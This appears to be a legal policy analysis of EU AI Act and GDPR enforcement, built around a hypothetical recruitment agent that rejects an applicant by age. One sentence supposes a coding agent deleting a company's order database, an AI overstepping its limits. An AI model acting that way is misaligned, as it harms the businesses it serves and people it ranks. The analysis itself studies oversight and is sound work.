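Suppose the Canadian firm first sells its agent in early 2028, so the high-risk rules apply from the start. In March the agent rejects the 59-year-old applicant in Kraków, and in June she complains to the Polish authority. Her rejection email includes a reference to the EU database and the run number, and the companies have kept their logs.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Where |
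|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Show that an agent was involved | The rejection email | The applicant | Poland |
| 2. Find the product and its provider | The product's entry in the EU database | European Commission | Online |
| 3. Find the deployer | The customer record for run 81734 | Canadian firm; the staffing company can confirm it | Canada and Spain |
| 4. Reconstruct the run | Instructions, tool calls and their results, permissions | Canadian firm, staffing company and toolmaker | Canada, Spain and Singapore |
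| 5. Test the cause | Standing instructions, the exact model version and a way to rerun the case | Canadian firm and US laboratory | Canada and the US |
| 6. Decide who answers | The provider's initial assessment, instructions for use, contracts and a record of changes | Canadian firm and staffing company | Canada and Spain |

The first two steps take an afternoon, because the applicant has the email and anyone can look up the entry. The authority then writes to the Canadian firm and its EU representative. The firm's log shows that the agent gave her 85 points and rejected her at the next step, where it applied a standing instruction from the firm to prefer applicants likely to stay for at least ten years. The document reader had returned her full work history, so it didn't cause the rejection.

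One suspicious line isn't proof, so the officials ask the firm to rerun the case 100 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Rejections in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was in March | 92 |
| Without the line about staying ten years | 6 |
| With that line, but with every sign of her age removed from the CV | 9 |

These invented results would show that the instruction causes the rejection and that it does so because of her age. Ezell and colleagues would call this cause a system factor. The officials should watch the reruns or repeat them independently, since the firm has an interest in the outcome.

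The Canadian firm's one remaining defense is to argue that the staffing company became the provider by substantially modifying the agent when it connected the document reader. This argument fails because the firm's own assessment covers outside document readers, so the authority can name the Canadian firm as the provider responsible.

If the assessment had not covered them, the staffing company might have become the provider of its own version, even though the reader had nothing to do with the rejection. Under Article 25, provider status depends on who modified the system, not on whether the modification caused the harm. But the Canadian firm would still be the provider of the standard agent, which contains the same instruction and is used by its other 299 customers. The authority could act against the standard agent without first deciding who the provider was in Kraków.

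If the line had come from the staffing company's own settings, the officials would turn to Spain instead, and a test of the Canadian firm's standard agent would find nothing wrong.

### The same complaint without an identifier or a log

Now suppose the email names only the staffing company and nobody has a log of the run.

| Step | Evidence that remains | Who holds it, and where | How far it leads |
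|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Show that an agent was involved | The company's notice to applicants and its explanation of the decision | Staffing company, Spain | To the staffing company |
| 2. Find the product and its provider | Invoices and contracts | Staffing company, Spain | To the Canadian firm, if the staffing company used only one such agent |
| 3. Find the run | None | Nobody | Nowhere |
| 4. Reconstruct the run | Her CV and the email | Applicant, Poland; staffing company, Spain | To the result, but not the steps before it |
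| 5. Test the cause | The agent as it is now | Canadian firm, Canada | To faults that still exist |
| 6. Decide who answers | Contracts and the provider's documents | Canadian firm, Canada; staffing company, Spain | To the likely provider, without proof of what its agent did |

According to the law firm Freshfields, rejected applicants may have a right under Article 86 to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The staffing company would have to provide it, but may know little more than the agent's final ranking. The Polish authority can also ask its Spanish counterpart to obtain the invoices. If the staffing company used three recruitment agents in March, the invoices would narrow the search to those three.

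Testing the current agent with pairs of made-up CVs could show that it discriminates by age today. If the Canadian firm deleted the line about staying ten years in April, the test would find nothing. A positive result wouldn't prove what happened in March either, because the laboratory may have replaced the model since.

The authority could also look for discrimination in the staffing company's files. Suppose they show that the company rejected 70 of 100 applicants over 50 and 40 of 100 younger applicants with similar qualifications. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. The authority would have good evidence of discrimination, but it couldn't tell whether the discrimination came from the agent, the company's settings or its recruiters.

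If the Canadian firm never logged the run, it has probably breached its logging duties, and the authority can act on that without proving discrimination. If the firm kept the log for six months and then deleted it, it may have done nothing wrong, but the authority could still require changes if tests show that the current agent is biased. The applicant would have no record of how the agent treated her and would have to rely on the pattern in the staffing company's files.

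## From one country's finding to a measure in every country

The Polish authority now knows that the Canadian firm's standing instruction caused the rejection in Kraków. The firm's other customers, most of them outside Poland, have the same instruction in their agents. Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act set out the **safeguard procedure**, by which one member state's measure against an AI system can spread to the other 26. This takes up to three months from the first state's notification if nobody objects, and normally up to six if somebody does. The firm itself could correct the fault for every customer in an afternoon.

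### The steps and the clock

The July 2026 amendments left the periods unchanged. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the procedure runs as follows:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. This step has no deadline.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the period, which can't exceed 15 working days.
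3. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority provisionally bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system on its own national market. It notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months from receiving the notification to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and every authority must take suitable measures in its own market without undue delay.
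5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company, and decides within six months of the notification. If it approves the measure, all member states must restrict the system. If not, the first state must lift its measure.

For practices that the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation, the three months become 30 days and the six months become 60 days.

In the example, the Polish authority finishes its evaluation on Monday 4 September 2028, three months after the complaint. Under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, published on EUR-Lex (2024), the authority must normally give the firm at least ten working days to respond before it issues an order. The table assumes the firm refuses to change the instruction and the authority always acts the day after a deadline.

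| Step | Without an objection | With an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Authority invites the firm to respond | 4 September 2028 | 4 September 2028 |
| Authority orders a correction | 19 September | 19 September |
| Last day to comply | 10 October | 10 October |
| Poland restricts the agent and notifies the others | 11 October | 11 October |
| Period for objections ends | 11 January 2029 | 11 January 2029 |
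| Last day for the Commission's decision | No decision needed | 11 April 2029 |
| Other states must act | From 11 January | From 11 April at the latest |

If the agent ranks 1,000 applicants a day outside Poland, it will rank about 92,000 people between the Polish notification and 11 January, or 182,000 if the case runs until 11 April.

A willing authority can move much faster by giving the firm one day to comply instead of 15 and, in urgent cases, holding the hearing after the order. The French authority doesn't have to wait for January either. Under Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, it can use the Polish evidence without further formalities, and it must presume that the agent breaks the rules unless its own investigation shows otherwise. In a GDPR case, by contrast, the other authorities mostly wait for a lead authority's draft. The three- and six-month periods therefore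 matter mainly for states that are unwilling or too busy to act.

A country may object in good faith. Spain might test the agent in November, after the firm has quietly deleted the line about staying ten years, and find no age bias. Both authorities would be right about the version they tested, but the Commission would have to rule on the version Poland tested, which nobody uses any more. The Commission has six months from the Polish notification to decide, so an objection on the last day allowed leaves it only three. The Act doesn't specify what happens if the Commission misses the deadline.

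If the US laboratory sold the agent itself, the AI Office alone would decide, so there would be no round of objections. One decision could cover every national market, provided the Office first told the authority responsible for each. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that splitting enforcement between the Office and national authorities could make it harder to intervene in time. For this step, however, having the Office decide alone looks simpler, although the Office has no deadline for finishing a case.

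### Cases that follow a different route

If a provider has decided that its system isn't high-risk even though Annex III lists the use, Article 80 lets an authority check that decision and order the provider to comply. The limit of 15 working days doesn't apply. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority takes a provisional measure, and the same three-month period for objections follows. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces a fine.

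Article 82 covers a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. The authority can order the company to remove the risk, but the Commission has no deadline for its review. *The Law of Stop* points out another weakness, which is that the other states don't automatically have to follow a measure the Commission approves.

If a coding agent deletes a company's order database, the authority may be unable to order any measure under Articles 79 and 82, even if it establishes exactly what happened. Article 79 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so damage to property isn't enough. Even if the deletion did endanger people, the agent may have broken no rule in the Act, since most of them don't apply to it, and Article 82 covers only high-risk systems.

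### An agent that changes during the procedure

Article 79 requires the firm to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, not only those in Poland. If all its customers use the hosted version, the firm can end the discrimination in every country by deleting one line, before any other authority has looked at the case.

An uncooperative firm can use the same speed to get around a measure, for example by closing "version 4" in the morning and offering the same software under a new name in the afternoon. The Polish notification has to identify the system, and giving only a name and version number makes this easier. It would be safer to describe the provider, the function and the fault, so that the measure covers any version with the same instruction. If the firm didn't enter the new name in the EU database, an authority could also act without proving any bias, under Article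 83, which covers formal failures such as missing registration.

Moving the agent from Ireland to a server in Toronto would change little legally, because the Act applies whenever people use its output in the EU. Transferring it to a new company would cause more trouble, because the authority would have to evaluate and hear a new provider, though it could reuse its evidence.

A case from June 2026 shows how quickly a government can stop an AI service when one company controls it. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to act. Both models were back by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

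The order was so fast partly because it left out most of what Article 18 guarantees. The government never published it and disclosed no specific security finding, whereas a European authority must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. Ninety minutes may be right for a model that helps attackers break into power stations. For a biased ranking, giving the company ten working days to answer the evidence seems an acceptable delay, if the agent can't send rejections on its own in the meantime.

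### What a provisional measure can do

A provisional measure can restrict an agent without banning it completely. The Polish authority could let employers keep using the agent only if a recruiter approves each rejection, or bar the firm from taking on new customers until it has changed the instruction. Such restrictions are easier to justify than a ban while the facts are in dispute, and they do less damage if the Commission later finds them unjustified.

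But the measure may not reach the staffing company. Article 79 lets Poland restrict an agent on the Polish market, which would stop employers in Warsaw from subscribing. The Canadian firm supplied this agent to the staffing company in Spain, which uses it to rank people in Kraków. A Polish ban on sales doesn't clearly cover the use that led to the complaint.

Poland would therefore need Spain's help well before January. Under Article 23 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, Poland can ask the Spanish authority to take enforcement measures. Spain must do so "without delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days. Spain may refuse for much the same reasons as it could for a request for information, or because it thinks the request conflicts with EU product law. If the two authorities can't agree on a language, Poland sends its request in Polish, Spain replies in Spanish, and they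 arrange translations.

### Withdrawing a service that runs on the internet

For a hosted agent, a withdrawal means the firm stops supplying it to new customers. A recall also affects existing customers, because the Act's definition includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The firm would suspend their accounts or cancel their access codes. If customers run the agent on their own servers, each must switch it off, unless the agent checks for a license that the firm can revoke.

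If the firm ignores the order, Article 14(4)(k) of the Market Surveillance Regulation allows an authority to require the removal of content that refers to the product, or a warning on the page where customers log in. Only if that fails can the authority order online service providers to restrict access to the page. The risk must be serious, no other effective means can be available, and a member state may require a court's approval. It's uncertain whether age bias in recruitment is a serious risk. The decision depends on the nature of the hazard and its likelihood, and most experience in judging this comes from products that burn, choke or poison people.

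Blocking an agent's login page may also fail to stop the agent. A customer needs the page to set the agent up, but the agent's own traffic may use different addresses. If Polish internet companies blocked the page in Poland, the staffing company could still log in from Madrid, and rejections could keep arriving in Kraków. The firm could also move the page to a new address within hours. A block works best against a service with many small customers who won't bother to look for a way around it.

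### Partial stops and unfinished tasks

The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but *The Law of Stop* notes that no public authority has the power to press it. An authority can only order a company to disable the agent, and more than one company may have to act. The article identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, and halting it at any one of them leaves something running or unrepaired.

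| What someone stops | Who could do it in the example | What may continue or remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | US laboratory | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools | Staffing company | Attempts to retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's software | Canadian firm or its hosting company | A copy that someone starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | US laboratory | The agent's software, with tool calls already sent |
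| The processors | Whoever controls the hardware | Emails already sent |
| The electricity | Data center or power company | Emails already sent, possibly with damaged logs |

An abrupt stop can also do harm. The agent might have ranked 100 job applicants, with ten to invite and 90 to reject. When the order arrives, it has booked three interviews and sent 40 rejections. If the firm cuts the server off, 57 people are left waiting for an answer, including seven the agent was going to invite, and the employer may hire one of the three candidates who happened to come first. *The Law of Stop* compares this problem with a chemical plant, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because a sudden halt can cause the accident they want to prevent. The AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define one.

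A good order would therefore specify how to stop the agent. The firm would accept no new vacancies, hold back unsent rejections, save the logs and pass the remaining applications to a recruiter before switching the agent off. The 40 people who have already been rejected need a separate remedy, because disabling the agent doesn't reopen their applications. *The Law of Stop* proposes delaying some actions that are hard to reverse. Here, holding every rejection for a day would barely inconvenience employers, and the last batch could be stopped before it was sent.

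Its author also had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to be stopped, while for informational and economic harms nobody had clear authority to intervene. Incident databases depend on what gets reported, so the percentage is only a rough guide. The difference between lacking the means and lacking the authority still matters, because a faster safeguard procedure won't help if the company that receives the order can't carry it out.

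*The Law of Stop* criticizes the Act for not requiring anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. The Market Surveillance Regulation partly fills this gap by requiring authorities to have procedures for checking that companies have taken the corrective action. For an agent, a useful check would use a test account and review the staffing company's outgoing email, rather than rely only on a letter from the firm.

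### Companies abroad and models without an owner

The Canadian firm's authorised representative in the EU can receive an order but probably can't change the agent, and may be little more than a small office with a mandate. If the firm hasn't appointed a representative, that is a formal failure under Article 83. The authority can then set a deadline and, if the firm ignores it, restrict or recall the agent without showing that the agent discriminates, so this may be the easiest case to win against a firm that doesn't answer letters.

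Fines are harder to enforce. Polish officials can't take money from a bank account in Toronto, and courts in common-law countries such as Canada traditionally refuse to collect another state's penalties. If the firm has an office or other assets in the EU, the authority can try to collect the fine from those. Otherwise, the real sanction is losing European customers. The Spanish authority can order the staffing company to stop using the agent even if no one in Canada cooperates. How much pressure this puts on the firm depends on how much of its income comes from Europe.

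Openly released software may have no provider that officials can put under pressure. The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have transparency duties. A free recruitment agent would be covered, but its developer might be anonymous. Officials could ask the website that hosts the download for help, because online services must cooperate with them in specific cases. *The Law of Stop* found no AI-specific instrument aimed at these hosting sites. Removing the file also leaves existing copies in use, so a recall would mean finding everyone who had downloaded it.

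The Commission has the same problem with models. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the US laboratory could comply by switching its model off. A company that has published its model's weights can stop offering them, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Authorities would have to concentrate on the businesses that use those copies, since these are deployers with an address in the EU. The deployer's duties don't cover someone running a copy at home for private purposes.

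### What ordinary products show

According to the European Commission, authorities under the AI Act can exchange information through existing EU tools, of which ICSMS is the most important for this procedure. Recording a national measure there counts as the notification that starts the three months. The database also holds test reports, companies' corrective actions and other states' objections, so the French authority could see what Poland tested and whether Spain disagrees. For serious risks that extend beyond one country, authorities must in addition send an immediate alert through the system now called Safety Gate.

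Alerts spread information better than they remove products from the market. Spielwarenmesse, which runs a toy fair, reports that the Commission's web crawler scanned over 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found more than 20,800 products that Safety Gate already listed as dangerous. Sellers were therefore still offering thousands of products after an official warning. The number doesn't show how many of the offers disappeared afterwards. Agents would probably be harder to find this way, because a renamed agent has no photograph or model number to match.

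The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, reaches a similar conclusion about products in general. Its *Closing the gap between rules and reality* finds that the legal foundation is robust, but that the gap between the rules and what happens in the market is growing as trade moves online and supply chains become global. Its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* calls for adequate and predictable funding, and for future revisions to address the specific features of AI.

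Joint investigations could prevent some of the disagreements that lead to objections. If Poland, France and Spain test recruitment agents together, they will see the same results on the same version, and each can use the findings in its own case. But Article 74, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them no power to issue a joint decision, so each would still have to act in its own market. Article 74 also refers to the Market Surveillance Regulation's rules on joint activities, which require authorities to publish their agreement. If that requirement applies here, a provider of recruitment agents could learn about the investigation before officials ask for its logs, so the authorities would do well to secure the logs before publishing the agreement.

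The Commission has to evaluate the Market Surveillance Regulation by the end of 2026. The findings will inform an upcoming revision, according to the Commission's survey, which is reproduced in a response from the wood-panel industry, EPF's *MSR Evaluation and Impact Assessment* (2026). Two small additions would help with agents: a fixed deadline for answering another state's enforcement request, and a clear power to restrict an agent's use on people in a country where nobody has bought it.

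## What the GDPR's one-stop-shop shows about delay

The AI Act's safeguard procedure has not yet been used for high-risk agents, because the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. The closest precedent is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which national authorities have handled cross-border cases since 25 May 2018. One authority leads each case, and the others mostly wait for its draft decision, as they did for 40 months in one case against Facebook.

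### How a case moves between authorities

The leak of CVs to Singapore would be a cross-border case under the GDPR. The Spanish staffing company decides why and how to use applicants' data, so it is the main company that has to answer for the leak. Mildebrath (2024), in *Newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement in cross-border cases*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the steps that would follow a complaint:

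1. Article 56 gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main establishment, usually its central administration. Here that is Spain. The Polish data protection authority forwards the complaint from Kraków and remains the applicant's contact.
2. Under Article 60, the Spanish authority investigates, shares relevant information with the authorities in Poland and France, and sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft becomes binding. If Spain accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
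3. If Spain rejects an objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit. The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can give itself another month. If it still can't agree, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. Spain must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.
4. In an emergency, Article 66 lets the Polish or French authority act at once on its own territory, for up to three months. It can also ask the Board to order final measures, and the Board has two weeks to answer.

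This works well for a simple complaint, because the applicant deals with an authority that speaks her language and the company deals with only one authority. But the GDPR's deadlines start only when the lead authority sends out its draft decision, so the investigation before that has no deadline.

Only companies based in the EU can use the one-stop-shop, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Cross-Border Complaint Stats to April 2023* (2023) explains. If the Canadian firm had no office in the EU, it would have no lead authority, and Poland, France and Spain could each act against it directly.

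### What the figures show

The national authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and issued 572 final decisions, according to the EDPB (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that they also started 1,299 procedures under Article 60, up from 982 in 2024. The system was busier, but these counts are a poor measure of its speed, since one case can involve several procedures and many of the decisions close cases from earlier years.

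No official median duration appears to be public. A new law will require the Board to publish average durations. These will be better than nothing, but they will combine quick settlements with investigations that last for years.

According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Commission has received 1,927 cross-border complaints as lead authority since 2018 and has concluded 1,519 of them. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the number of open complaints grew by about a third, to 408. At that pace it would need roughly two years to clear them even if no more arrived. It had concluded 79 percent of the complaints received since 2018, down from 82 percent a year earlier (*Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

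The large investigations are slower. Ireland had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025 and issued seven final decisions under Article 60 that year. It also sent 88 provisional decisions in cross-border matters, so the pace may improve.

Ireland received 21 percent of all the complaints that authorities referred to one another between 2018 and 2021, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. Together with Luxembourg and five other countries, it received 72 percent. Ireland's share of the 572 final decisions in 2025 was higher, at roughly 30 percent, or about 170, if the Board counts each Irish settlement as a final decision. No comparable figure for Luxembourg alone seems to be available, but Luxembourg matters less for its number of cases than because Amazon and PayPal have their European headquarters there.

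### The complaints against Facebook and Instagram

On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, now called Meta, argued that its contract with users allowed it to use personal data for personalized advertising. The complaints went to the Austrian and Belgian authorities, but the Irish authority took the lead because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin.

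| Date | What happened | Months since the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | noyb complains in Austria and Belgium | 0 |
| August 2018 | Ireland opens its inquiries | 3 |
| October 2021 | Ireland sends out its draft decision on Facebook | 40 |
| April 2022 | Ireland sends out its draft decision on Instagram | 46 |
| 5 December 2022 | The Board settles both disputes | 54 |
| 31 December 2022 | Ireland adopts its final decisions | 55 |

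The Irish draft on Facebook accepted Meta's argument about the contract and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for poorly informing users. Several other authorities objected, and the Board rejected the argument. On 4 January 2023, Ireland announced that it had fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram.

Most of the delay in the Facebook case, which people often cite as an example of authorities quarreling, came before any other authority could formally object. That stage took 40 months, almost three quarters of the total. The dispute between authorities then took 14 months, and Ireland needed less than one more month to turn the Board's ruling into a decision.

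The decisions did not end the dispute over the advertising. Meta switched to a different legal justification, and in July 2023 Norway, which takes part in the system but is not in the EU, used Article 66 to ban the practice on its territory for three months. On 27 October the Board ordered Ireland to impose a ban everywhere the GDPR applies. The order came 65 months after the complaints and less than four months after Norway acted. Meta's court challenges to the Board's decisions from both years were still pending when the Board published its annual report in May 2026.

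### The Irish regulator and its critics

Ireland gets most of the criticism because it supervises most of the large technology companies. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among them. ICCL objects that no other authority can step in until the lead authority produces a draft decision.

In 2021 critics said that Ireland had left 98 percent of its big technology cases unresolved. The Irish regulator said that by April 2023 it had concluded 75 percent of the cross-border complaints it led. The figures differ mostly because the two sides count different things as a result. The critics were looking for formal decisions, whereas the regulator counts every complaint it has closed, and in 2025 it reported 163 amicable settlements against 208 closed complaints. A settlement often gives the person who complained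 what she wanted, such as a copy of her data, but it doesn't establish whether the company is treating millions of other users unlawfully.

The regulator also denies that it goes easy on companies. It says it is conducting "by far the biggest number of large-scale cross-border investigations", and its fines since 2018 total €4.04 billion. In 2025 it imposed about 46 percent of all GDPR fines by value, nearly all of that in one €530 million fine on TikTok. But the critics Mildebrath cites point out that a €1.2 billion fine on Meta followed ten years of proceedings and came to less than 6 percent of the company's 2022 profit.

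Some evidence suggests that lead authorities are too lenient. Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* reports that by 2024 the Board had settled nine disputes between authorities, and each time it told the lead authority to change its draft. But only contested drafts reach the Board, so these nine may be unusual. Michal Bobek, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, called fears of under-enforcement "hypothetical and unsubstantiated" in 2021, before most of those disputes had reached the Board. The evidence that Ireland has been slow is clearer than the evidence that it has been biased.

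### Six causes of delay

The first cause of delay is that the companies are concentrated in a few countries. In September 2023, 87 percent of Ireland's cross-border complaints concerned ten companies, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Agrees on GDPR Cross-Border Enforcement Reform*. One hard legal question about one company can therefore hold up many complaints. The evidence for the concentration is solid, but the number of months it adds is unknown.

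Delay from differences in national procedure is harder to measure. Countries disagree about when a company has the right to be heard and what counts as a draft decision. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a law firm's commentary, lists inconsistent national standards among the system's main failings, and EU lawmakers evidently agreed. The evidence is plausible, but most of it comes from people who work with the system, and nobody seems to have calculated how much time these differences add.

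The missing deadline for the draft decision is a better-supported explanation for the delay, because the Facebook case spent 40 of its 55 months in the stage that had no time limit. One case can't prove a general rule, but Ireland would probably have moved faster if it had owed the other authorities a draft within 15 months.

Disputes over the scope of an investigation do the most damage when they come late. In the Meta cases, the EDPB told the Irish regulator to investigate further. The regulator went to court, arguing that the EDPB had no power to order this, and lost in January 2025, more than six years after the complaints. But such disputes are rare. The EDPB's *Register of final one-stop-shop decisions* lists 1,603 decisions, while the EDPB issued only nine rulings on disputes before 2024 and none in 2024 or 2025. The EDPB sees the lack of recent rulings as progress in building consensus,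 but it could also mean that fewer contested drafts have reached the EDPB.

Appeals delay the effects of a decision, but they don't explain why the first decision took so long. The Irish regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, so a company with good lawyers can put off payment for years by appealing. The Board was a party to 15 cases before the EU's courts in 2025.

Finally, authorities are short of staff. The Irish regulator received 45 percent more new cases of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024 but concluded only 12 percent more. It had 295 staff at the end of the year. It says many complainants now use AI tools, which add to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. Market surveillance authorities should expect the same. Short staffing is a good explanation for the growing Irish backlog in 2025, but a less convincing one for the delay in the Facebook inquiry, which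 began in the GDPR's first summer, before a backlog under the new law could build up.

### What changes in April 2027

The European Parliament and Council responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It applies from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints* (2025).

Under the regulation, a complaint must include the complainant's name and contact details, information that helps to identify the company, and a description of the alleged breach. An organization that files a complaint must also show that it is properly constituted and, if it acts on the complainant's behalf, that she has authorized it. An authority can't demand further information before it accepts the complaint, although national rules on things like language and signatures still apply. If something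 is missing, the authority must tell the complainant within two weeks. Once the Polish authority has accepted a complaint, the Spanish one can't reject it as inadmissible.

Within three months of confirming that it leads the case, the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the main facts, the legal questions and the planned scope of the investigation. The others have four weeks to comment. If the authorities can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead authority must ask the Board to decide. After that, the others normally can't object to the scope when they see the draft decision. Under these rules, the dispute over scope in the Facebook case would have had to take place in the first year.

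The main time limit is 15 months for the draft decision, or 12 in simple cases. The lead authority can extend the 15 months once, by up to 12 more, in exceptionally complex cases. Suppose the applicant in Kraków complains about the leaked CVs in May 2027, the authorities dispute the result, and everyone takes as long as the law allows.

| Step | Longest time allowed | Months since the complaint |
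|---|---|---|
| Poland forwards the complaint and Spain confirms that it leads | 12 weeks | 3 |
| Spain sends out its draft decision | 15 months | 18 |
| Other authorities object | 4 weeks | 19 |
| Spain refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months | 22 |
| The Board checks the file | 4 weeks | 23 |
| The Board decides | 2.5 months | 25 |
| Spain issues its final decision | 1 month | 26 |

With the full extension, the case would take about 38 months, which is still much less than 55. Without a dispute or an extension, Spain would have to finish in about 20 months.

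An authority can miss these deadlines without losing the case. Under Article 14 of the regulation, a late step remains valid, which sensibly stops a company from escaping a decision because the authority was late. But a complainant can go to court over an authority's failure to handle her complaint, and the court must take missed deadlines into account. Other authorities can also apply some pressure. If the lead authority extends the 15-month deadline and then misses the new one, an authority that has warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country, and the law presumes that the matter is urgent. On a literal reading, this presumption doesn't apply if the lead authority overruns the first deadline without extending it.

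| Cause of delay | What the regulation does | Does it solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies concentrated in a few countries | Leaves the choice of lead authority unchanged | No |
| Differing national procedure | Adds common rules on complaints, hearings and access to the file | Partly |
| No deadline for the draft | Sets a limit of 15 months, with one extension | Mostly, if authorities respect it |
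| Late disputes over scope | Brings the discussion forward and lets the Board settle it | Mostly, for cases that start with a complaint |
| Appeals | Leaves appeals against final decisions to the courts | No |
| Scarce staff | Adds a shorter route for complaints that companies have already put right | Barely |

The regulation therefore addresses the stage that caused most of the delay in the Facebook case. The new limits apply only to complaints and investigations that begin after it takes effect, so any of Ireland's 408 open complaints that are still unresolved then will continue under the present rules.

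Both sides of the earlier argument have doubts about the new rules. EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that the final text may entrench old problems and create new ones. In IAPP's *Ireland's DPC commissioner says long-term effects of cross-border enforcement harmonization uncertain*, Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, says there is a "question mark" over the time limits. About 45 percent of his staff already work on complaints, and he worries that the new deadlines will draw people away from larger investigations. If so, the authorities could become less effective even if they meet their deadlines.

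### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's action against ChatGPT shows how quickly one authority can act when it doesn't have to wait for a lead authority. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the one-stop-shop didn't apply because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order on 30 March, ten days after the fault, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

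OpenAI responded to the Italian regulator's order by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about a month later, after giving users more information, adding a way to object to the use of their data for training and introducing an age check. The order succeeded in getting the company to fix problems, and some of the changes also reached users in other countries.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and hadn't been transparent with users (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024)). It also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and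 GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI in Europe.

Rijo reports in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* that the court found Italy had lost its jurisdiction once OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. By then, the Italian investigation had been running for months. The court didn't clear OpenAI of breaking the law. Mildebrath had already warned in January 2024 that if a company moves its main establishment during a case, the case moves with it. This can happen without bad motives, since any foreign firm that grows in Europe will eventually open an office there.

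The Italian case is a good argument for fast temporary measures and against slow penalties. The Garante issued its order within ten days, while the facts were fresh. It took another 19 months to decide on the fine, which gave the company time to change its legal position. But one success doesn't show that speed is always right. The Garante acted before it had finished investigating, and a mistaken order would have needlessly cut off a whole country from the service. The ban also applied only in Italy, so people in the other 26 member states kept using the same product.

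### A lead authority, many authorities or one office

The AI Act has no lead authority, and it divides providers between the national authorities and the AI Office.

| | GDPR: lead authority | AI Act: national authorities | AI Act: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act against the provider | The lead, and others temporarily in an emergency | Each authority in its own market | The AI Office |
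| When authorities settle disagreements | Before the final decision | After the first national measure | No formal round of objections |
| Where a case can stall | Before the draft decision | During the first authority's evaluation | During the Office's investigation |
| What others can do if it stalls | Take urgent measures for up to three months | Open their own case | Act against deployers, but not against the provider |

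The national model is better than the GDPR's for the Canadian firm's recruitment agent, because Poland can act without waiting for Spain and any dispute between countries comes after the first measure. Under the GDPR, countries argue before a decision is made, while the practice usually continues. An agent that ranks 1,000 applicants a day would rank about 1.2 million people in the 40 months that Facebook's case took to reach a draft decision.

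This speed leads to duplicated work and sometimes conflicting results. The AI Act also repeats the GDPR's biggest gap by setting no deadline for the first authority's evaluation. The gap matters less under the AI Act because a slow authority can't block the others. But if every authority assumes that another will do the work, none may start.

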